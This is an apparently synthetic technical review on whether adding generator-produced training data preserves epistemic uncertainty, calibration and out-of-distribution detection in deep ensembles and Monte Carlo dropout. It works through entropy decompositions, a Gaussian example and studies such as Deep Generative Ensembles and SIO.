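# Does adding synthetic training data preserve epistemic uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection in deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout?

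## How deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure uncertainty

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout estimate how much to trust a neural network's prediction. Each method produces several predictions for the same input and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. Engineers use these estimates to refer doubtful cases to a person, choose which new examples to label, and flag inputs unlike anything in the training set. Increasingly, they also enlarge the training set with synthetic examples generated by a second, previously trained model. Researchers are divided on whether disagreement among predictions still means the same thing when the training set includes synthetic examples.

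### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more informative data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it, while their uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no reference book could.

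The same split applies to a classifier, a network that assigns a probability to each possible label of an input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, points out that if we knew an input's true label probabilities exactly, we would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels remained possible.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which measurements the model receives. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, which removes some of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the decomposition a modelling convention in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. This matters little here because the measurements stay fixed and only the training examples change.

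### Training and querying the two methods

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explained why a prediction can be uncertain even when its softmax output is 0.99. Training picks out one function that fits the data. Far from the data, that function continues along its existing trend, often to an extreme score, which the softmax layer converts into a probability near one. Another function that fits the data equally well might have given the opposite answer, so the remedy is to collect several functions and compare them.

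A *deep ensemble* does this by brute force. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe:

1. Choose one network design and a number of copies M. Their default is five.
2. Give each copy its own random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the entire training set, in its own random order, to minimise the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label).
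4. For a new input, run all M networks, average their probabilities to get the prediction, and compare them to get the uncertainty.

In step 3, every copy trains on the full dataset, whereas a statistician might expect each to get a different resample. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried resampling and it made results worse; a standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data. If someone adds synthetic examples to the pool, every member gets the same examples with the same mistakes.

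*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting by switching off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network T times, with different units switched off each time. They use the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. The method works on any existing model trained with dropout because it does not change the network. In one of their tests, networks trained on a small record of atmospheric carbon dioxide had to extrapolate far beyond it. The network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted a senseless value, and leaving dropout on did not correct the prediction but made the outputs vary widely enough to warn the user.

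Both methods can be interpreted as approximations to Bayesian inference, which would average over every setting of the weights in proportion to its plausibility given the data (the *posterior* distribution). This is infeasible for real networks, so the *members* (the networks of an ensemble or the passes of a dropout model) serve as a small, approximate sample from the posterior. According to an explanation reviewed by Gillis and Trappenberg, separately initialized networks settle into distinct regions of low loss, whereas dropout passes all stay close to a single solution. They conclude that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The spread of dropout's predictions also depends on the dropout rate, which the user sets. Deep ensembles usually do better but take M times as much computation to train.

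### From disagreement to a number

Write $p_m$ for member m's probabilities over the C classes and $\bar p$ for their average. The *predictive entropy* is the entropy of that average,

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \log \bar p_c, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m .$$

It is zero when the averaged prediction puts everything on one class and largest when it spreads evenly. It measures total uncertainty and cannot separate the coin from the Swahili word. The *expected entropy* is the average of the members' own entropies,

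$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m],$$

and serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty: the doubt that each member has by itself. What remains is the *mutual information*,

$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m],$$

the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty in classification. It is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities.

Two classes and two members are enough to see it work. Entropies here use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.

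| Members' probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so predictive entropy is also the same. In the top row, each member is fairly confident but the members contradict one another, as expected when epistemic uncertainty is high. In the middle row, the members agree that the two classes are about equally likely.

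In the bottom row, the members still favour different classes, but mutual information is almost zero because each member spreads its probability across the classes. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a known weakness of the measure. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the arithmetic of the decomposition but argues that neither the parts nor their sum is suitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty. If mutual information falls after synthetic data is added, the cause may be that the members agree more or that each is less confident.

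Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on the ImageNet image dataset for twelve methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but for a closely related decomposition the paper puts the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. Higher mutual information after a change in training data therefore doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty rose, since the increase may reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

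In regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, variances replace entropies. Each member of a deep ensemble predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

### Unfamiliar inputs and calibration

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the real training data. OOD detection means flagging such inputs, here by their high uncertainty. An OOD input remains OOD even if a synthetic training example resembles it.

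Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. As they added members, the ensemble's predictive entropy on letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which remained highly confident on some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Disagreement can reveal an out-of-distribution input only if the members' learned functions differ on it.

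Two scores summarise OOD detection. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Both depend only on how the inputs rank. Halving every uncertainty score changes neither, so a model can become far too certain on all inputs and still score as well on detection as before, although a threshold set for the old scores would now accept more inputs as familiar. Evidence about OOD detection therefore cannot replace evidence about the size of the uncertainty estimates, or vice versa.

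*Calibration error*, usually expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy over bins of confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points. ECE is computed from the averaged prediction, so it does not measure how much members disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that ECE varies with the choice of bins, and that good calibration on familiar data is a poor predictor of behaviour on shifted data.

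### Generated samples and other kinds of augmentation

Augmentation is the general name for adding artificial examples to a training set, and it covers practices that have little in common.

A *generator* is a model that is fitted to data and can then produce new samples. Common types are the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples while another learns to distinguish them from real ones; the variational autoencoder, which compresses examples into short codes and decodes random codes into new examples; and the diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. A *generated sample* is a labelled training example drawn from a generator, typically by requesting an example of a given class. With n real and m generated samples, the *mixing ratio* is m/n. A hospital that adds 3,000 generated scans to 1,000 real ones has a mixing ratio of 3,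 and the generated scans carry three quarters of the weight in its training loss unless it weights the two kinds differently. The baseline is the *real-only model*, which is the same model trained on only the 1,000 real scans.

Flips and crops each start from one real image and keep its label, because the user assumes that a cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat. The original deep ensemble method included an optional step that added roughly similar artificial examples to the training data by copying each input and shifting the copy slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

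Blends are different again. Mixup, the best-known technique, draws two real examples and a random weight λ between 0 and 1, then averages both the inputs and the labels:

$$x' = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y' = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

Mixup labels a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog as (0.7, 0.3), so training pushes the network toward less confident predictions for inputs between classes. A generated sample usually has a single definite label, so evidence about blends may not apply to it. This includes the finding, recounted in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (Wu and Williamson, 2024), that Mixup inside an ensemble can worsen calibration.

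Some users fit a generator only to their own n training examples, so its output derives entirely from those examples, the generator's design and random numbers. Others take a generator pretrained on a large outside collection, such as images from the web, and perhaps adapt it to their own data. A pretrained generator can carry information that the n examples lack, but it can also produce images resembling the inputs that the user wanted to treat as unfamiliar. Both approaches involve *generator uncertainty*, meaning that finite data do not determine which generator is right. A training set drawn from a single fitted generator does not represent the other generators that could be right.

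### Two meanings of "preserve"

Suppose someone adds generated samples to an ensemble's training set and its mutual information drops by half. Has the procedure preserved epistemic uncertainty?

Suppose adding synthetic data cuts a model's epistemic uncertainty estimates by half. The baseline standard compares the new estimates with those of the model trained only on real data, and by that standard uncertainty was plainly not preserved. The error standard compares the new estimates with how wrong the new model is likely to be, so the drop is correct if the model's avoidable error also halved. Much of the dispute comes from people applying different standards to the same result.

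The error standard requires a way to measure how wrong a model is. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) splits a model's expected loss on an input into *Bayes risk*, the loss that even a predictor with the true probabilities would incur, and *regret*, the loss beyond that. Bayes risk corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, and regret is the part that better knowledge could remove. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on predicting epistemic uncertainty directly, argues that an estimate of regret is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty.

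Under log loss, mutual information equals the expected regret if test labels come from the model's own spread of members, as *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) shows. In the top row of the table, if each member has an equal chance of being exactly right, the averaged prediction (0.5, 0.5) has a regret of 0.368 nats whichever member is right, and the mutual information is also 0.368. If the labels come from a different distribution, the equality can fail badly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that a model's uncertainty is an expectation under its own probabilities, while its performance is measured externally, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

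Suppose the true probabilities for those two members' prediction are (0.9, 0.1), and generated samples are added to the training data. If the samples are informative, both members may move to (0.9, 0.1), and mutual information and regret both fall from 0.368 nats to zero. The estimate then fails the baseline standard but meets the error standard, which is the desired result when data are useful. If the samples instead carry a generator's mistake, both members may move to (0.1, 0.9). Mutual information still falls to zero, but regret rises to 1.758 nats. The members agree perfectly in both cases, so their outputs alone can't show whether the samples helped. Determining that requires real labels that neither the generator nor the ensemble has used.

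## The view that generated data makes models too certain

The most pessimistic view of generated training data starts from the case where every ensemble member learns the same mistake from the generator. A fitted generator is only one of many possible estimates of the distribution behind the real examples, but training every member on its output treats that estimate as correct. The members' predictions can then agree closely where training on the real data alone would have left them divided, making the ensemble more certain but no more accurate.

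Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) made the strongest case for this view in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*. They describe as "naive" the common practice of drawing one dataset from a generator and treating it as real data. They object that this ignores uncertainty about the generator and so understates the uncertainty of whatever the user computes from the data.

### The integral over generators

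Let T be the result that the user wants, such as the predicted probability that a patient has a disease. Write $D_r$ for the real dataset, θ for the parameters of a generator and $D_s$ for a generated dataset. Van Breugel and colleagues express what the real data imply about T as

$$p(T\mid D_r)=\int p(T\mid D_s)\;p(D_s\mid\theta)\;p(\theta\mid D_r)\;dD_s\,d\theta .$$

The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

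- $p(\theta\mid D_r)$ is the distribution over generators, given the real data. If the real data include only a handful of patients over 80, generators that disagree about such patients can fit the data equally well, and this distribution is wide. It expresses generator uncertainty.
- $p(D_s\mid\theta)$ is the distribution of the datasets that one particular generator can produce. Two runs of the same generator give different patients.
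- $p(T\mid D_s)$ is the distribution of results from one particular generated dataset. For a neural network it has some width, because training involves chance.

The integral is intractable for a GAN, but sampling approximates it. Each of K repetitions draws a generator, draws a dataset from that generator, and trains a classifier on that dataset. The spread of the K predictions estimates the uncertainty about T.

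An ordinary deep ensemble trained on one generated dataset repeats only the last step. The law of total variance, a standard identity, shows how much that omits:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T\mid D_r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid D_s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T\mid D_s]\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T\mid\theta]\big).$$

The ensemble estimates the variance inside the first term. The other two terms come from the choice of dataset and the choice of generator, and neither can be negative. So an ensemble trained on one generated dataset has, on average, at most the spread given by the integral. This inequality does not establish whether the ensemble's spread is larger or smaller than the real-only model's.

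Statisticians were accounting for uncertainty about the generator long before deep learning. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, review the classical method of multiple imputation, in which the publisher of a dataset releases several synthetic versions and draws new generator parameters for each. Differences among the versions carry uncertainty about the generator into the final analysis. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to individual samples. It fixes the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a sample, varies the model's parameters over their posterior distribution, and uses the variation in the output as a guide to the sample's quality.

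### How large the error can be

An example simple enough to solve exactly gives a sense of how large the effect can be. The example is original to this report.

Suppose we have n = 100 real measurements from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 1. Their average, $\bar x$, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The generator is a Gaussian with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation 1. We draw m = 900 points from it, pool them with the real points, and average all 1,000.

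Anyone who takes the 1,000 points as real will compute a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.032$. But the generated points scatter around $\bar x$ and not around the true mean. If the 100 real points happen to average 0.15 too high, the 900 generated points repeat that error. Write the average of the generated points as $\bar x+e$, where e has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}=0.033$. The pooled mean is

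$$0.1\,\bar x+0.9\,(\bar x+e)=\bar x+0.9\,e ,$$

with variance $0.01+0.81/900=0.0109$ and hence a true standard error of 0.104. The naive figure understates the uncertainty 3.3 times. A nominal 95% confidence interval built from it contains the true mean only about 45% of the time.

The generated points have not helped at all. The pooled mean is slightly less accurate than the mean of the 100 real points, because it includes the extra noise e. Reported uncertainty fell by two thirds while the error rose a little, so the procedure fails both the baseline standard and the error standard. For any n and m, the factor by which the naive figure falls short is

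$$\sqrt{1+\frac{m}{n}+\frac{m}{n+m}} .$$

| Generated points added to 100 real ones | Naive standard error | True standard error | Understated by a factor of | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.112 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 900 | 0.032 | 0.104 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 9,900 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 15% |

With only 100 real points, the true error stays near 0.1 however many generated points are added, while the naive estimate of the error shrinks towards zero. A Bayesian who started with a flat prior on the mean and treated all 1,000 points as real would get a posterior standard deviation of 0.032. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout roughly approximate this kind of inference, so there is reason to expect the same problem in them. Experiments are needed to tell whether the disagreement of real networks shrinks in this way.

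The generator in this example has the right shape and the right standard deviation. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) studied less favourable cases. They simulated clinical records with five variables, fitted generators to between 50 and 5,000 of them, drew as many generated records as there were real ones, and repeated the procedure 200 times at each size. They then analysed the generated records alone. A known correction for this design multiplies the naive standard error by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$, where m is the number of generated records and n the number of real ones. With m = n, the naive standard error should be 29% too small.

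For average age at n = 5,000, the naive standard error from Synthpop, a conventional statistical generator, was 27% too small, which is close to this prediction. With CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables of mixed numbers and categories, it was 46% too small at n = 50 and 79% too small at n = 5,000. The overconfidence grew with more real data because the formula for the naive standard error assumes that errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the errors of estimates from CTGAN's output shrank more slowly.

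Decruyenaere and colleagues found the same thing in census records. They treated 45,222 records as the whole population, trained a generator on 5,000 of them, and computed 95% confidence intervals for average age from 5,000 generated records. Intervals from the real samples contained the population average 95.5% of the time, compared with 12% for intervals from CTGAN's output. The correction raised that only to 13%. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), a follow-up, points out that the standard formulas don't account for how many real records the generator learned from. Both studies cover averages and regression coefficients, so they show that generator uncertainty can be large in practice but not how much of it an ensemble of networks would miss.

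### One generator or twenty

Van Breugel and colleagues tested ensembles. Their remedy, the *Deep Generative Ensemble* (DGE), applies the deep ensemble method to the generator. It trains K copies of the generator on the same real data from different random starting weights, draws one dataset from each copy, trains one classifier on each dataset, and averages and compares the classifiers' predictions. Van Breugel and colleagues treat the K trained generators as draws from $p(\theta\mid D_r)$, which they describe as a crude approximation.

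Van Breugel and colleagues used CTGAN on six tabular datasets: two toy problems with two-dimensional inputs, and records of income, breast cancer, prostate cancer and Covid-19. For most of these, they trained each generator on 2,000 real rows and generated 2,000 synthetic ones. The classifiers were small neural networks, scored on real rows that were not used to train any generator. The score was the AUC, here the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This AUC measures how well the classifier predicts, whereas the AUROC for OOD detection is calculated by ranking inputs by uncertainty.

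| Training data | Classifiers | Mean AUC on real test data |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 1 | 0.927 |
| One generated set | 1 | 0.889 |
| One generated set | 20, averaged | 0.897 |
| 20 generated sets, concatenated | 1 | 0.912 |
| 5 generated sets, kept separate | 5, averaged | 0.920 |
| 20 generated sets, kept separate | 20, averaged | 0.929 |

Averaging 20 classifiers trained on one generated set gained only 0.008 over a single classifier, and giving each of the 20 its own generator gained another 0.032. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of generators, and little from averaging many networks. The real-data figure comes from one classifier, not an average of 20, so the result of 0.929 does not mean that generated data beat real data. DGE exceeded the real-data figure on only two of the six datasets, income and Covid-19.

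DGE's advantage also depends on the kind of data. With three other tabular generators, DGE again beat the ensemble trained on one synthetic set, by 0.022 to 0.082 in mean AUC. The difference almost disappeared in a preliminary test on images, which used a small diffusion model and four generators. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the ensemble trained on one synthetic set scored 0.716 and DGE scored 0.725. On CelebA (faces), both scored 0.927. Training on real data gave 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on CelebA. The image generators lost a good deal of information, and using several of them recovered very little of it.

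To study uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues compared three groups of 20 classifiers: a deep ensemble on one generated set, a deep ensemble on the 20 sets concatenated, and DGE. On two-dimensional toy data, they mapped the standard deviation of the 20 predictions at every point and drew each group's class boundary next to the one learned from real data. The boundaries differed markedly in almost every case. Yet the classifiers in both deep ensembles disagreed little there, and they remained confident in sparse regions even on a class boundary. The DGE classifiers disagreed much more, and did so in the sparse regions, where the generators had the fewest real examples to learn from.

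Concatenation fails, even though the combined set contains the output of all 20 generators, because it turns disagreement among generators, which is epistemic, into apparent noise in the data. Suppose half the generators assign label A to a sparse region and half assign label B. Classifiers trained on separate sets each learn one of the answers with near certainty, so their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and their mutual information is close to the maximum of 0.693 nats. Classifiers trained on the concatenated set all get an even mixture of labels in that region, so each predicts (0.5, 0.5). Their mutual information is zero and their expected entropy is 0.693 nats. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore advise anyone who publishes several generated datasets to keep them distinguishable.

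The maps are good evidence that the spread of an ensemble trained on one generated set doesn't reflect errors in its boundary, but weaker evidence that DGE gets the size of the uncertainty right. Van Breugel and colleagues present them as pictures with different colour scales and don't score how closely spread tracks error. In their other test, they used real labels to measure accuracy on predictions above a confidence threshold. DGE was more accurate than the naive ensemble across thresholds and about as accurate as models trained on real data. However, this test evaluates the confidence of the averaged prediction, and an ensemble can do well on it even if its members disagree too much or too little.

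They also found that testing on generated data can hide the problem. They trained a classifier on one part of a generated set and tested it on the rest. Across five datasets, its mean AUC was 0.841 on the held-out generated data and 0.738 on real data. On one toy dataset, it scored 0.819 on generated data but 0.508 on real data, about the same as guessing. The training and test parts share the generator's errors, so learning those errors improves the score on the test part. On the Covid-19 records, however, the classifier scored lower on generated data than on real data. A user who tunes uncertainty estimates or thresholds on held-out generated examples could also be misled by these shared errors.

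### Refitting generators to the same real data

The Gaussian example can test DGE because the correct spread is known to be 0.104. Fitting a Gaussian mean involves no random starting weights, so refitting the generator to the same 100 real points gives the same generator every time. Each member pools those points with its own 900 generated points and computes $\bar x+0.9e$, where $\bar x$ is the same for all members and $e$, the sampling error in the generated points' mean, differs. The members' results have a standard deviation of 0.03, so even with thousands of generators, the ensemble would show less than a third of the true uncertainty.

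The *bootstrap* adds the missing variation. Each member gets its own resample of 100 points, drawn from the real data with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. The generator is fitted to this resample and produces 900 points, and the member trains on both. The averages of the resamples have a standard deviation of about 0.1, which approximates how much the averages of fresh sets of 100 real measurements would vary. Combined with the 0.03 from generation, this gives a standard deviation of 0.104.

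| How each member gets its data | Spread between members |
|---|---|
| Same 100 real points, same 900 generated points | 0 |
| Same real points; generator refitted to them; new generated points | 0.030 |
| Same real points; generator fitted to a bootstrap resample; new generated points | 0.095 |
| Bootstrap resample as real points; generator fitted to that resample; new generated points | 0.104 |

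Each member has to train on its own resample of the real points, because sharing the original points makes the members' results more similar, so their spread understates the true error. The shortfall is small at a mixing ratio of 9, where real points make up a tenth of the pool. At a mixing ratio of 1, sharing the real points would leave a spread of 0.071 against a true error of 0.112.

A theorem by Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, explains the pattern. They considered K models, each trained on the output of its own generator, and split the expected squared error of their average:

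$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\mathrm{MV}}{K}+\frac{\mathrm{SDV}}{K}+\mathrm{RDV}+(\mathrm{SDB}+\mathrm{MB})^2+\text{noise}.$$

Model variance (MV) covers variation among datasets from one generator and randomness in training. Synthetic data variance (SDV) covers variation among generators fitted to the same real data. Real data variance (RDV) is the variation that would appear if the whole process were repeated with a new real dataset. SDB and MB are the biases of the generator and of the downstream model. Only MV and SDV shrink as K grows and produce disagreement between members. RDV affects all members alike because they all come from one real dataset.

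The theorem covers models trained only on generated data, but the variance of the pooled mean splits the same way. MV is $0.03^2=0.0009$, SDV is zero because refitting changes nothing, and RDV is $0.1^2=0.01$. In this example, more than nine tenths of the variance is in RDV, the one term that DGE cannot detect. Räisä and Honkela also describe the extreme case of a generator that returns the real data. All K datasets would then be identical, and the members would differ only through their own training, however few real examples there were.

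Van Breugel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They fitted every generator to the same real data, as in the deep ensemble recipe, and hoped that separate generators would overfit in different ways. Neural generators vary with their starting weights, unlike the Gaussian one. Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) measured this variation in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*. They trained groups of 30 diffusion models that differed only in initialization, on artificial data arranged in eight clusters, and compared how faithfully and how completely each model reproduced the clusters. When they cut the training data from 10,000 points to 2,500, the 30 models differed more from one another.

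So restarting a neural generator partly indicates how little data it had. But Morales and colleagues also found that the differences depended on the network's design. With the data fixed at 10,000 points, networks with one or eight processing blocks varied more than networks with two or four. The generator's apparent uncertainty can therefore change even when the real data stay the same. Their measure also compares models trained on one dataset, so it has no counterpart to RDV.

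Bootstrap resampling made ordinary deep ensembles worse, and it could do more harm here because the generator would also have fewer distinct examples to learn from and may memorize them. Van Breugel and colleagues consider giving each of K generators a separate slice of the real data, but each would then have only 1/K of the examples. The bootstrap result is exact enough for a mean, but for neural networks it is a reason to try the method, not a guarantee that it works.

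Some errors remain however often models are refitted or data resampled. In the simulated clinical records of Decruyenaere and colleagues, older patients were more likely to die, but this relationship was almost entirely missing from CTGAN's output. On average over 200 fresh real datasets, the estimated effect of age on death was 96% too small at n = 50 and 98% too small at n = 5,000. Since new real data did not restore the effect, bootstrap resamples would not either. Classifiers trained on the output of many such generators would all tend to make predictions that did not depend on age. In the theorem, this shared bias is SDB. Ordinary deep ensembles have a similar problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the incompleteness of epistemic uncertainty estimates, gives a regression example in which systematic bias causes a deep ensemble to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

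### From replacing real data to adding to it

Van Breugel and colleagues replaced the real data with generated data in all their experiments. They had in mind a hospital or agency that publishes synthetic records because privacy rules forbid it to release the real ones. They did not test ensembles trained on real and generated data together, so the conclusion that adding generated data will make an ensemble too certain is an inference from their experiments. They also did not test Monte Carlo dropout as a predictor, although they suggest it as a way to vary the generator that needs less computation.

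The review by Abdel-Azim and colleagues supports the inference. They describe the usual method of augmentation, which adds the loss on generated examples to the loss on real ones and minimizes the sum as if all the examples were real. They write that work of this kind typically ignores the uncertainty introduced by generation, which can make intervals and tests invalid, and that accounting for this uncertainty in general remains an open problem. Their argument is statistical, and they report no measurements of disagreement in ensembles trained on mixed data.

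Keeping the real examples should soften the effect in two ways. First, where real examples are dense, each member can learn the correct answer from them despite the generator's mistakes. Second, generated examples have little influence when they are few relative to the real ones. In the Gaussian example, adding 10 generated points to 100 real ones understates the uncertainty by a factor of only 1.09. A generator pretrained on outside data may lower the true error as well as the reported error.

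A dataset with a low overall mixing ratio can have much higher ratios within small groups. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe the common practice of generating extra examples of rare outcomes or under-represented patients because real ones are scarce. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 real patients, including 10 of some rare type, and a generator with no other information about that type adds 500 synthetic ones. The mixing ratio is 0.05 for the whole dataset but 50 for the rare group. Applied to the average of some measurement, the formula from the Gaussian example gives a factor of 1.05 for the whole dataset and about 7 for the rare group.

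## The view that generated data leaves uncertainty estimates sound or improves them

Researchers who expect generated data to help base their argument on the same rare cases. Suppose an ensemble has trained on only ten real patients of some type. Its members will probably disagree about the eleventh, and a detector that treats disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input may reject that patient, even though the patient belongs to a known class. If the generator has captured what such patients look like, training on a few hundred generated ones lets the members agree on the right answer. Uncertainty then falls because error has fallen, which meets the standard that uncertainty should track error.

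Supporters of this view make two other arguments. Generated examples may act as a regulariser by stopping a network from relying on accidental features of a small dataset. A user can also choose to generate examples near the inputs on which ensemble members disagree. Experiments give each argument some support, but nearly all of them measured accuracy, detection or calibration, and few measured disagreement after training.

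### More images of the known classes

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), in *SIO*, tested whether extra images of the known classes improve OOD detection. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, they drew one million labelled images from a GAN and combined them with the 50,000 real ones. They minimised a weighted loss,

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{generated}},\qquad \alpha=0.8,$$

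by filling a fifth of every training batch with generated images. The mixing ratio was 20, but the weighting gave the generated images only the influence they would have at a ratio of 0.25. The real-only network trained for the same number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues then compared 18 detection methods with and without the generated images. They also tested 10 or 11 methods on two subsets of ImageNet. "Near" OOD images resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network, while "far" ones include handwritten digits and textures.

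| Real training data | OOD images | Mean AUROC, real only (%) | Mean AUROC, with generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 86.25 | 89.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.05 | 94.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.63 | 77.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 80.29 | 83.65 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | near | 85.35 | 87.47 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | far | 91.76 | 93.63 |
| ImageNet, 100 dog breeds | near | 97.07 | 97.32 |
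| ImageNet, 100 dog breeds | far | 97.60 | 97.98 |

Every average rose, but the gain on near images for CIFAR-100 comes mostly from one method, which rose from 63.70 to 72.00. Without that method, the average gain is about 0.1 points. Eight of the 18 methods got worse on these images.

Detection also depends heavily on the weighting, α. When Zhang and colleagues varied α on CIFAR-10, detection improved for values between 0.2 and 0.9. Pooling the million generated images with the real ones corresponds to an α of about 0.05, and that made detection worse than training on real data alone. The choice of generator also mattered. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the network trained only on real data had an AUROC of 89.0, averaged over near and far images. The best of seven generators raised this to 91.7 and the worst to only 89.3. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues chose categories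 that generators can draw plausibly, so those results were obtained under favourable conditions.

AUROC can rise because familiar images get lower uncertainty scores or because foreign images get higher ones. Under the gap-filling argument, familiar images should get lower scores. Zhang and colleagues instead favour an explanation closer to regularisation, in which networks learn shortcut features that foreign images can also trigger, and a more varied training set weakens their dependence on these shortcuts. In support, they found that detection generally improved as they generated more images, and that it could improve even when accuracy did not. But more images would also fill more gaps, so we can't use this evidence to choose between the two explanations.

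They tested single networks, without deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, and measured neither calibration nor epistemic uncertainty. Their result is a good reason to doubt that generated images must damage OOD detection, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ensemble members would still disagree where they should.

### Synthetic road scenes

Generated data can also help correct a model's confidence after training. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of 40 networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. The networks had already been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving images, and were tested on scenes at night, in rain, snow and fog, and on Indian roads.

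They adapted a pretrained diffusion model to turn a map of pixel labels into a matching photograph, with a text prompt setting the conditions. This gave them labelled scenes of conditions absent from the training data. They used these scenes for *temperature scaling*, which leaves a network's weights unchanged and divides its raw scores by a constant chosen to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy.

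On real photographs, calibration error fell for all 40 networks in rain, 38 in snow, 37 in fog, 36 at night and 29 in India. Scaling with synthetic scenes worked less well than scaling with real photographs of the same conditions, but clearly better than scaling with ordinary Cityscapes images. So synthetic scenes are a useful substitute when there are no labelled photographs of the right conditions.

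This evidence concerns calibration in single networks, and better calibration doesn't necessarily preserve disagreement between ensemble members. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), dividing their logits by 5.4 changes the predictions to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Mutual information drops from 0.368 to 0.020 nats, even though the averaged prediction and its calibration stay the same.

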